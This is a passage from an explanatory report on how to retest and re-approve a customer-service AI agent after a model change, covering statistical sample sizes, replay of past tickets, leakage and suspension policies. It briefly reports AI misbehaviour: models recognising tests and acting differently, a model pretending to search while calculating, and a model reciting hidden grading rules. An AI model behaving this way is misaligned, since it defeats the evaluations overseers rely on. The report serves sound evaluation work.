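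The number of cases required rises quickly once failures appear. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated controllers, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The retailer's March test had 15 errors in 500 cases, an observed error rate of 3%, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.6%.

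### Comparing two versions on the same cases

A bound describes one version. After a model change, the retailer also wants to know whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, and the most informative way to find out is to run both on the same cases and compare them case by case. Suppose it does this with 300 cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 258 | 12 |
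| **Old model wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The old model is right in 270 cases and the new one in 278, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92.7%. Only the 32 cases on which they disagree help show which is better. The old model is right in 12 of these and the new one in 20. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about 1 point worse to 6 points better. This is weak evidence that the new model is better overall.

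Pairing the cases makes the comparison more precise because both models are tested on the same easy and difficult requests. If the retailer had tested each model on a separate sample of 300, the margin of error would have been about 4.5 points instead of 3.7. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about policy reports, follows earlier statistical advice to use paired differences, and runs each configuration three times to see whether the differences persist.

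There are 12 regressions to examine, whatever happens to the average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures regressions as a share of the cases the old model got right, which here gives 12 of 270, or 4.4%. That rate doesn't measure how much harm each regression would do, so a person still has to read all 12 and judge that. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting regressions beside the change in accuracy and treating each as a reason to investigate, since the test itself may be at fault. It never counts an inconclusive test as a pass.

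A regression in one component may not affect the final answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced the search tool that supplied passages to a question-answering model. One replacement lost the relevant passage on 143 questions, but the model had already answered 119 of these wrongly. It had answered the other 24 correctly, and all 24 became wrong. Counting lost passages would have overstated the damage about sixfold. But someone who knew only that most losses were harmless might have missed how reliably the others caused errors.

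The plan sketched earlier requires a new model to match at least 485 of the 500 reference answers because the old one did. An equally accurate new model would fall short nearly half the time by chance. The retailer could instead decide beforehand how large a fall in accuracy it will tolerate, then test whether the data rule out anything worse. If the models are equally accurate and disagree about as often as they did in the paired example, about 265 cases give an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 5 percentage points. Ruling out a fall of 2 percentage points with the same chance takes about 1,650 cases.

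### Agents that vary between runs

Some of the 12 regressions may be due to chance. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 all five times. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios, and 16 gave mixed results. When replayed only once, such cases can appear to regress or improve even though nothing has changed.

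Average scores are steadier. The overall score in *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, and *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points for two agents over three complete runs. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analysed 60,000 runs, found that single-run scores for the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even when the researchers set the model's randomness to zero. A 2-point gain between versions could therefore be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, for a set of 500 coding tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole set and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, since halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

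Repeated runs show whether the agent handles a case reliably, but they are a poor substitute for new cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.78 between repeated runs of the same task. At that correlation, running 100 cases five times each estimates average performance about as precisely as running 121 different cases once each. The retailer should therefore use most of its testing budget on different cases and repeat only incidents, near misses and apparent regressions.

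### Stopping early

With a fixed number of trials, testing continues even when the answer is already obvious. A sequential test checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. The classic version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, keeps a running score. Suppose the retailer wants to distinguish an agent that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the better agent and a 10% risk of accepting the worse one. The steps are:

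1. Start the score at zero.
2. After a correct decision, add ln(0.8/0.9), which is −0.118. After a wrong one, add ln(0.2/0.1), which is 0.693.
3. Accept the agent if the score falls to −2.25, reject it if the score reaches 2.89, and otherwise run another case.

An agent that makes no mistakes passes after 20 cases, and one that makes only mistakes fails after five. Each mistake cancels out about six correct decisions. An agent with either 90% or 80% accuracy would need around 54 cases on average, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of cases and the same error risks.

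The limits in step 3 are wide enough to allow for repeated checking. If the retailer instead ran an ordinary test, checked the result after every case and stopped as soon as it was favourable, it would accept bad agents more often than the stated 10%, because each check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. *CELEUS* (2026) avoids this problem with a score that has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the hypothesis under test is true, however often anyone checks it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses similar scores to let auditors choose their next cases based on earlier results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule for ending evaluations early, but warns that the rule's conclusions could be unreliable if testers choose cases adaptively or the model changes during the test.

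### AgentAssay's savings

In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) applied Wald's sequential test to agents in shopping, customer support and coding scenarios. The whole study used five models and 7,605 runs, and cost 227 dollars. In a comparison of testing methods on four of the models, the sequential test took 22 runs for each check instead of the 100 used by a fixed test.

The test saved runs for these agents, but we can infer little from this about agents that make mistakes. Every run passed, so the running score always fell by the same amount and the test always stopped at run 22. An agent with occasional failures would need more runs, and one near the boundary would need many more. For comparison, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reports that a sequential test of robot controllers saved up to 32% of trials.

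Bhardwaj also tried to get more information from each run. A "behavioural fingerprint" reduces a run to 14 numbers that describe how the agent behaved, including the tools it called, the number of steps, the length of its output and its errors. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. This test detected differences in 86% of comparisons, while pass/fail testing detected none because every run passed. The 86% measures sensitivity to changes in how the agents worked, and some of those changes may have been harmless, such as looking up a policy before an order. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately introduced regressions, which would test whether fingerprints find real faults.

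The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing runs already recorded. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version has no recorded runs, so comparing it with the old one still requires live testing. The calculations also assume that runs are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout. These assumptions would fail if a supplier returned stored replies or updated the model partway through.

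The design's third verdict, "inconclusive", is more widely useful because it leaves the decision to a person. Suppose an agent must be right at least 85% of the time. In Bhardwaj's example, 45 correct answers out of 50 are inconclusive because the true rate could be as low as 79%. With the same 90% correct, 100 cases are still too few, and 200 are just enough to pass.

### How many answers experts must check

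Many outputs need a person to judge them, so reviewers' time usually limits the size of the sample. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) calculates how many judgements an organisation needs before it can release an AI system's answers without review. In the paper's setup, one model writes an answer and a second scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the first model tries again, and if no attempt reaches the threshold within the maximum number allowed, the task goes to a person. Experts judge a sample of the answers that would have been released. The organisation approves a combination of threshold and maximum attempts only if a statistical test shows that its error rate is below the organisation's tolerance, and then adopts the approved combination that automates the most work.

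The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the tolerance and the true error rate. In simulations with a 10% tolerance, a system that was wrong 5% of the time needed 600 judgements to have a 90% chance of reaching the target level of automation, while one that was wrong 9% of the time needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method of choosing which answers to check can avoid this inverse-square growth. An institution short of reviewers can therefore save more checking by using a better model than by using a better sampling plan.

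They also tested the method on questions about companies' financial reports, with a 5% tolerance:

| Judgements | Average share of tasks automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The AI system was the same in every row. With 1,000 judgements, the method approved a useful rule in three of 30 repetitions, and with 5,000 it did so in 29. The rule it usually chose could always have automated a quarter of the work, but with too few judgements the organisation lacked the evidence to use it. On a harder set of questions, 800 judgements were never enough at the 5% tolerance, although the best rule's observed error rate was only 1.5%.

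A retailer with a single rule to test would need fewer judgements than these totals. Cho and Sun spread theirs over three score thresholds, and by a rough calculation from their results, at most one in eight concerned the strict threshold that was eventually selected. The retailer could use all its judgements on one configuration. If two answers in its sample were wrong, it would need a sample of about 124 answers to show an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. The study drew its judgements from a benchmark whose answers the researchers had already graded, so it doesn't show how consistently people would apply one standard across 5,000 judgements. Its guarantee requires both models to stay fixed, so replacing either would require new judgements.

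### Retesting visual skills after a model change

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, asked whether those new tests are worth paying for. Their agents use visual skills, stored programs that guide where a model zooms in on a screenshot before it clicks. A skill that helps one model may hinder another, so after each change someone must decide whether to keep it. The researchers moved skills from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. They compared full retesting, partial retesting and a cheap replay in which the new model looked at the zoomed images the old model had chosen.

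Whether the skills helped depended more on the type of software than on the model. On one benchmark they raised accuracy by 10.4 to 17.7 points, and on the other they lowered it by up to 10.4 points or made no difference. No skill detectably switched from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the model changed. Keeping the old decisions was therefore the best policy in three of the four combinations of benchmark and model change. Replay alone did at least as well as every method that retested each skill on a limited budget.

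This is weak evidence against retesting. Retesting is meant to catch changes that reverse a decision, and the experiment contained no detectable example of one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Both changes moved to a larger model from the same supplier, and on one benchmark the final test could have missed effects smaller than 3.6 to 8.1 points.

Replay worked poorly in the 4% to 18% of tasks where the old model's zoomed images didn't contain the button the agent had to click. The new model was right at most 9% of the time with those images, but 21% to 45% of the time when it chose where to look. Refund replays have the same problem when a new model makes a lookup that nobody recorded.

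Even full retesting led to bad decisions when the sample was narrow. In the move to Sonnet, one skill raised accuracy by 1 point and another had no effect on 96 tasks from 12 applications, so the rule kept both. On 24 other applications, the first skill lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and the second by 10.4. Tasks from the same application resemble one another, so the sample was less informative than 96 unrelated tasks would have been.

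### What makes the formulas wrong

The same problem affects any sample of dependent cases. If 200 of the retailer's 300 test cases concern one faulty kettle, the agent may pass or fail nearly all of them for the same reason. The forced refund requests are an extreme example because the server is ordinary software. If it rejects one request for 500 dollars, it will probably reject 299 identical ones. The 1% bound is meaningful only if the attempts vary in amount, order and method, as real failures would. When cases come in groups, the calculation should treat the group as the unit, as Zhang and colleagues did with applications.

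The earlier argument for choosing a pass mark in advance also applies to these bounds. If Srivastava's team had responded to the bound of 0.137 by raising the limit to 0.15, the first test would have passed without any new evidence. Testing many versions also makes a false pass more likely. If the retailer tests 20 unacceptable prompts, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Cho and Sun correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they test several rules on the same data.

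Reusing the same cases after every change is harder to correct for. If staff keep adjusting the prompt to pass the same 500 cases, a score of 490 after a year may reflect their familiarity with the test. Zhang and colleagues fixed their decisions before running anything on the applications they used for the final score. The retailer could similarly draw a fresh sample of recent tickets for each major change, though people would have to write new reference answers.

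Finally, the formulas estimate the failure rate only for work that resembles the sample. Suppose the agent is wrong on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of product-recall claims. If recall claims make up 1% of requests, the agent's overall error rate is 1.2%. If a large recall raises their share to 30%, the rate rises to 6.7%, even though the agent hasn't changed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical limits on what agents can do over many steps, warns that such limits depend on assumptions about new conditions that audits do not test. A new sample would show the new proportion of recall claims, but it could not include a kind of request that no customer has made yet.

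## What a successful replay does not show

Suppose the retailer changes its server to add up all refunds on an order, and the new model then passes every replay. The manager now knows how the agent handles saved tickets when its tools return saved answers. But an approval would cover next month's tickets, from customers who can respond to what the agent does. The replays are least informative about those tickets where the new model behaves differently from the old one.

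### Repeatable, recovered or correct

People call a system "reproducible" if it gives the same answer every time it runs today, or if it gives the answer recorded in the past. The answer can be wrong in both cases. In April, for example, the old model refunded 80 dollars for headphones that a customer had returned two days late, although the reference answer was to refuse. If the old model grants the refund again in all five runs today, it is reproducible in both senses but still wrong. If the new model refuses all five times, it is repeatable and correct, even though it does not reproduce the April decision.

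Han measures the first two properties separately:

R_O = the average, over all cases, of the share of runs that give the case's most common answer

R_H = the share of cases in which today's most common answer matches the past one

If the new model refuses to pay for the headphones in four runs and pays in one, that ticket counts as 0.8 in the average for R_O and as a miss for R_H. Neither formula uses the correct answer.

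Repeating the replay several times also helps explain a mismatch with the record. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), a study of archived test results from a self-modifying coding agent, separates three causes: results that vary from run to run, an overloaded processor, and a test environment that no longer matches the archived one. If the repeated runs agree with one another but not with the record, something has probably changed since the original run.

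### Recovering a past decision

In the first of four studies, Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spanning 185 days. The cases covered credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. The instructions never changed, and each release handled each case three times. The second release matched the first in every case, so R_H was 1.000. It fell to 0.906, or 29 cases out of 32, for both the third and fourth releases. Every changed answer was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The cases that changed under the third release differed from those that changed under the fourth, so the steady score did not show which past decisions a bank could no longer recover.

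With only three changed cases out of 32, the true share of changed decisions could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%, even if the 32 were a random sample of a bank's work. Han doesn't count the changes as errors, since the newer releases' decisions may have been better.

Anthropic had also withdrawn a setting that helps with replay. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, and at zero it picks the most probable token each time. Claude Opus 5 now rejects requests that set the temperature to zero, and Anthropic never let customers fix the seed, the starting number for the random choices. Han tested these controls on a small open model run locally. The model gave the same decision in all five runs of every case when the temperature was zero, but R_O fell to 0.831 when neither control was set. Opus 5 was much steadier at its default settings, with one differing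 answer in 960 runs, but that answer turned a credit approval into a referral. Han presents it as proof that a hosted model can fail to repeat an answer and doesn't estimate a rate from it.

The third study removed randomness. Han used data from the credit-scoring company FICO to fit two versions of a simple model that turns five facts about a credit applicant into a risk score. The first version used 5,808 records and the second used 7,745, with the same code and thresholds. Han then ran both on 1,937 applications that were not used to fit either version. They ranked risky borrowers above safe ones almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each version gave the same application the same score every time, but the two versions reached different decisions on 23 applications.

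One of the 23 was the denial mentioned earlier, in which the score moved by 0.0092. The policy approves scores below 0.45, refers those from 0.45 up to 0.55, and denies the rest. The old version scored the applicant at 0.5580, a denial, and the new version scored the same applicant at 0.5488, a referral. The old scores of all 23 applicants were within 0.0161 of a threshold. The choice of thresholds made little difference, since at least 14 decisions changed under each of the 39 pairs that Han tried.

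R_H was 0.9881 in this study, which a bank might reasonably regard as a success, but it was zero for the applicant in question. Because the two versions were equally accurate overall, their disagreement gives no reason to think either was right about that applicant.

### Repeatable answers that ignore the case

Han's second study kept one small model and changed how many copies of it worked on a case. In the simplest arrangement, one agent read the case and decided. In another, ten agents worked in layers. The first layer read the case, later layers read only reports from earlier ones, and a final agent decided. With the temperature at zero, each arrangement gave the same decision every time it was run on the same case, but the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A retailer therefore can't assume that test results from one arrangement apply to another just because both are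 stable. The result doesn't show that larger teams are generally more cautious, because Han designed the agents' roles, and those roles partly determined the direction of the differences.

In a separate sweep without a fixed temperature, Han increased the number of agents from one to 50. R_O fell from 0.912 with one agent to 0.750 with five, then recovered to 0.875 with 40. The recovery looks like an improvement until one checks whether different cases still get different answers. Han measures this with

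D_V = the average, over the four types of case, of H(q) / log L

where H(q) is the entropy, or spread, of the usual answers within one type, and L is the number of answers allowed. If eight cases split evenly between two allowed answers, that type scores 1. If all eight get the same answer, it scores 0. D_V fell from 0.324 with one agent to 0.086 with 40, by which point the system escalated all eight money-laundering alerts. It had become more stable partly because it had stopped distinguishing between them.

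The fourth study repeated the sweep on 32 real applications from the FICO data. The most extreme result came from a single agent at temperature zero, where R_O was 1.000 and the complete written record was identical across all runs of each case. The agent approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the older credit model had denied. At the other end of the sweep, with 50 agents and no fixed temperature, the small model denied 30 of the 32 applicants, while a larger one referred 30.

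The models had three and eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than the ones a bank would use. Adding agents also changed the number of calls and the amount of text each agent read, so the sweep can't isolate the effect of a longer chain. D_V is also unsteady with so few cases. For the larger model with 40 agents in the second study, it was 0.214 with five runs per case and 0.414 with three.

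Han also tried to measure whether the agents repeated their reasoning, using a proxy that treated two records as equivalent if they contained the same numbers and the same recommended actions at every stage. The proxy couldn't identify what a number referred to or distinguish "approve" from "do not approve". A single agent passed in a quarter of the cases, and larger teams passed in none. More stages mean more chances to fail, so the scores don't show how much the reasoning changed.

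### When the agent takes a different path

In the cases above, the agent received all its information before deciding. Most agents act in steps, and each action affects what happens next. Automated driving is the clearest example of the problem this creates. Engineers record a drive, then let new software steer a simulated car along the same road while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. If the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind keeps its speed and hits the simulated car, though a real driver would have slowed down. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark of recorded drives, cites earlier work in which most interventions in this kind of simulation were caused by vehicles that did not react.

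A later paper on the same benchmark, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), offers simulated vehicles that react to the test car. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths because their behaviour is hard to model. The simulation therefore depends on assumptions about other road users that the recording can't confirm.

How well a replay predicts performance depends partly on what it measures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published replay scores with scores from simulations in which traffic reacts. Across seven systems, the distance between the software's planned path and the human driver's path had no reliable relationship with driving performance. A replay score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight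 systems. Even so, one very cautious system ranked third on replay but fifth in reactive traffic, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Eight systems are a small sample, but the result agrees with the earlier evidence that favors checking stated conditions over requiring an exact match.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly software agents diverge from a recorded run. Gonuguntla stopped a coding agent partway through a task, rebuilt its working environment, and let a different model continue. In control runs, the original model continued from the same point. After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs differed from the record at the next action, compared with 6% or 35% of the control runs, depending on the model. Only 3% to 8% of the later recorded states were still valid after an early switch, compared with 34% to 39% after a late one.

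Gonuguntla counted any difference in the exact command as a departure, so some departures were probably as harmless as looking up a policy before looking up an order. More worryingly, predictions made from saved logs got the outcome wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the live run was a success, while always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases are very few, though, and the two small models solved at most 3% of the tasks. A refund ticket also takes far fewer steps than a programming task, so a new run has fewer chances to depart from the recorded one.

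A high overall score can hide the failures that matter most. In one scenario from *CTE-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated software services, the simulator must predict a service's replies to 40 requests made after a change to the service. A simulator that ignored the change and gave the old service's replies would be right on 34 requests, or 85%, but wrong on all six that the change affects. Some of those six replies differ only because earlier rejected requests left different totals in the service's memory.

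Suppose the refund agent's new model asks for a photograph before refunding a damaged kettle. The old model never asked, so the ticket contains no reply. The customer might have sent a photograph, given up, or complained. Another model could invent a reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) similarly simulated tool responses for OpenAI's coding agents in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. With access to the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only services, their simulator produced runs that a second model mistook for real ones 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it was guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. But even a convincing simulated reply is a guess about what the customer would have done.

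### Powers that no past case used

Statisticians have a partial remedy for different choices, which is to reweight the recorded results. If the old agent sometimes took the action that the new one prefers, those cases can count for more:

V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × new(aᵢ) / old(aᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the recorded result of case i, such as whether the customer complained, aᵢ is the action taken, and new(aᵢ) and old(aᵢ) are the probabilities that the new and old agents would take that action in that case. Suppose the old agent offered store credit in a random 10% of doubtful claims and the new one would do so in 50%. Each recorded offer of credit then counts five times. If the old agent never offered credit, there are no recorded offers to weight. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that standard methods can't evaluate such actions, because the historical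 data contain no results for them.

The weights become unmanageable on longer tasks because the ratios for each step are multiplied together. If the new agent is half as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded steps, the case has a weight of less than one thousandth. The retailer would need an enormous archive to learn much from such cases.

Past cases may not fully test an agent's new power. If the retailer raises the agent's refund limit from 100 to 500 dollars, it can replay past claims in that range that people decided and compare the agent's decisions with reference answers. But those claims can't show whether fraudsters will send more 400-dollar claims once they notice that no person checks them. A replay may test even less if the retailer gives the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, because old refund tickets may never lead it to use the tool. It could show no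 regressions without testing the tool at all. The retailer needs new cases for the tool, including attempts to redirect someone else's parcel, and a test copy of the order system to run them in.

### Past cases that leak into training or tuning

A past case is a fair test only if the model hasn't already learned the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for public test questions that models could write out in full, with answers, when neither was in their input. One recent model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of a well-known set of programming problems. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among four models. That correction is severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

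The same paper describes Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of Kimi K3.1, a model that stated hidden grading rules in 23% of its attempts at a set of agent tasks. When someone edited a task to contradict one of those rules, the model kept applying the old rule. An agent trained on the retailer's past tickets could likewise keep applying the 60-day returns window after it shrinks to 30 days. It would score very well on replays of the old tickets but approve late returns from new customers.

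The retailer's tickets are private, so they are less likely than public tests to appear in a supplier's training data. They can still reach the agent if the retailer uses them for further training, or leaves them in the agent's memory or the documents it searches. A model can also learn a case's outcome in training without seeing the case itself. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, point out that a model trained in 2024 may have learned how share prices moved from 2018 to 2020, so a trading agent built on it can appear to foresee price movements when tested on those years. Removing company names helps only partly, according to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), because the model may recognise an event from other details. Cases from after the model's training ended avoid this problem, but there are few of them for a recent model.

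Repeated tuning against the same test cases also leaks information about them, though more slowly. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and the same test set decided which to accept. Under one common selection method, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement on separate data. The paper's own method accepted no such changes in 30 runs at each of two test-set sizes. It reveals to the model only whether a change was accepted, never the scores, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. With one proposal per round and a 5% error limit for the whole search, the tenth proposal after two acceptances has an error allowance of about one in a million. To meet it, the new version would have to beat the old one on about 20 cases and lose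 to it on none.

The stricter method produced a final program about as accurate as the best looser method did, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm there. They would matter more to an institution that approves each change as an improvement, since about one in five of its approvals would have rested on a false claim.

### Models that recognise a test

Replay relies on the agent behaving as it would with a real customer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, or may behave worse because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment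 evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

It is uncertain how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that stated they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Both can be true, since a model can be able to recognise a test without being able to act on that recognition.

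Replayed cases are harder to recognize as tests than invented ones. Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge whether a conversation was a test. It flagged at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. This is a reason to test the refund agent on saved tickets rather than scripted ones. The agent may still behave differently when a refund is real, so the retailer still has to compare replay results with the agent's behavior in live use.

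### People affected by earlier decisions

A replay can also raise doubts about decisions already made. Even before a replay, the retailer should have expected some errors, because the agent wrongly refused nine of 500 customers in the March tests. If live requests were similar and arrived at 20,000 a year, the agent wrongly refused about 40 people between 1 April and 11 May.

Replay can help find them. In the earlier comparison of 300 cases, the two models disagreed on 32, and the old model was wrong in 20 of those. It was also wrong in ten cases where the new model made the same mistake. Someone who read only the disagreements would find two-thirds of the old model's errors by reading about a tenth of the cases. They would miss the other ten errors, and nobody would tell those customers, so the reviewer also needs to check a random sample of the cases where the models agreed.

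If a replay's result differs from the original decision, that is a reason to review the decision, and people must judge it by the rules in force at the time. If they confirm that the retailer owed a customer 60 dollars, the retailer can simply pay the money and explain why. It has a weaker case for reclaiming a mistaken payment from a customer who applied honestly, because the mistake was its own. A wrongly denied loan is harder to put right, because the applicant may since have borrowed elsewhere at a higher cost, and reassessing the application would not refund the difference.

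A lender shouldn't simply apply the new version's answers to old applicants. In the FICO results, the refresh changed 1.2% of decisions without improving accuracy. At that rate, a lender with 100,000 past decisions would change about 1,200 of them with no evidence that the new outcomes were better. One reasonable policy is to reopen a decision when people find that it broke the lender's own rules or relied on a false fact, and to let it stand when two acceptable versions put the score on opposite sides of the threshold. The applicant denied at 0.5580 could fairly object that the outcome depended on how many records the lender had used to fit its model. The lender can better address that objection when it makes the decision, by having a person review scores close to the threshold.

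A lender must be able to explain a denial, whether or not it reopens old cases. Han points out that an explanation from the new version describes the wrong model, however accurate it is. Han had kept the old version, so the stated reasons for the denial could be tested by changing one fact about the applicant at a time. Each of three changes brought the score below 0.55, as expected if the reasons were correct. A retailer that rents its model can't do this after the supplier retires it, and can only show what the agent read and did. If the decisions need more explanation than that, the retailer should have a person make them or use a model it can keep.

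Institutions have an incentive not to replay old cases, because they may have to pay for the mistakes they find, and if they never look they can say they knew of none. If they decide before the replay which errors lead to a remedy, and set money aside for it, it is harder for them to avoid looking or to redefine the errors afterwards.

### Why replay is still worth doing

The best evidence for replay comes from Williams and colleagues, who tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these counts with those from real conversations. For misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds that were also measured with a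 set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, replay was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts.

Replay was less impressive when little had changed, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was 21-fold, on how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. The main cause was a difference between the software used for the replay and the software that served customers. Without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The retailer can reduce this risk by running replays through the same software as its live agent.

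Replay also doesn't require anyone to imagine the failure in advance. An automated search of the replayed conversations would have found the calculator trick before the model that introduced it was released. Replay is also practical to repeat. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replaying recorded industrial faults at every model update and accepting the update only if a separate checking program approves the agent's proposed actions.

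A replay that finds a serious regression can therefore stop a change before it affects anyone. A clean replay has to be combined with other evidence:

| Left open by a clean replay | Evidence that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Whether the past decision was right | Reference answers written by people under the rules of the time |
| What would have followed a different action | A simulation that reacts, then a small live trial |
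| How the agent uses a new power | New cases written for it, run on a test copy of the system |
| Whether the agent had learned the answers | Recent cases, kept hidden, and old ones with a changed rule |
| Whether it behaves differently in real use | Monitoring of live decisions |
| Failures too rare to appear in the sample | Targeted tests, and limits enforced outside the model |

The retailer can start collecting live evidence before the agent regains any authority. In shadow running, the changed agent decides live cases but its decisions have no effect, so the retailer can test it on customers' current problems. But the customers never see those decisions, so they can't respond to them. To learn whether customers send the photograph of the kettle or give up, the retailer has to let the agent deal with some of them directly, with a person approving each refund.

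## How authority is suspended, re-approved and restored

The retailer receives about 55 refund requests a day and needs about a week to replay past cases and repair the server. On 11 May it therefore has to decide who will handle those requests before it has any evidence about the new model.

### What the agent may do in the meantime

An organisation can suspend the agent's autonomy until new evidence arrives, let it continue until a deadline for retesting without giving it more authority, or let it continue until someone notices a fault. The choice depends on how bad a mistake could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what would be lost by stopping the agent.

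Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes by reversibility: those with no outside effect, those that reverse automatically, those that people can reverse only with effort or compensation, and those that nobody can reverse. For example, a mistaken refund takes effort to recover, while sending one customer's address to another is irreversible.

| Default after a change | Defensible when | Example |
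|---|---|---|
| Suspend autonomy until evidence returns | Mistakes could be severe or irreversible, and people or an approved version can take over | An agent that denies loans |
| Continue until a retest deadline, with no new authority | Mistakes are small and reversible, limits outside the model cap the losses, and the deadline is close | The refund agent after a minor update |
| Continue until a fault appears | Actions have no outside effect or reverse automatically, and someone would soon notice a fault | An agent that sorts support tickets by topic |

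If a person needs five minutes for each refund request, suspension adds about 4.6 hours of work a day for the retailer. Letting the new model continue for a week could cost up to 14,000 dollars in wrong payments, because the server caps payments at 2,000 dollars a day. The likely loss is much smaller, but the cap doesn't protect customers whom the model wrongly refuses. Under R-BED's impact table, a major model change invalidates the judgement tests, so they can't justify keeping the approval in force, even until a deadline. Suspension is the better choice here, mainly because people can take over with a modest amount of extra work.

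Waiting for a fault would work badly for refunds, because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but few report being overpaid.

Suspending an agent can also do harm. If a bank suspends one that blocks fraudulent card payments, either the fraud goes through or staff must hold thousands of honest payments for checking. The bank might reasonably keep the agent running under closer watch, or switch to a simpler set of fixed rules.

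How much authority an AI system keeps after a change depends on how much risk the organisation will accept, as well as on the evidence. One of Shajari's tests applied two policies to the same finding, that market conditions no longer matched those in which a simulated trading agent had been evaluated. The cautious policy ended live trading and limited the agent to proposing orders of at most 1,000 dollars. The other let it keep trading live, with orders of up to 5,000 dollars. The organisation should decide how much risk to accept before a change arrives, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running.

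### Urgent security fixes

Suppose the maker of the refund interface discovers that outsiders can use it to send refunds to their own accounts, and releases a repair the same day. Installing the repair creates a configuration the retailer hasn't tested, but waiting for the tests leaves the interface vulnerable. The retailer can install the repair at once and have people approve every refund until the tests are finished.

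The bank with the fraud-blocking agent has a harder choice, because it can't safely leave the hole open, run the repaired agent untested, or switch the agent off. Its least bad option is probably to install the repair and keep the agent running with narrower powers. The agent might still hold suspicious payments for review but no longer cancel them. The bank would test the repaired component first and everything else within days.

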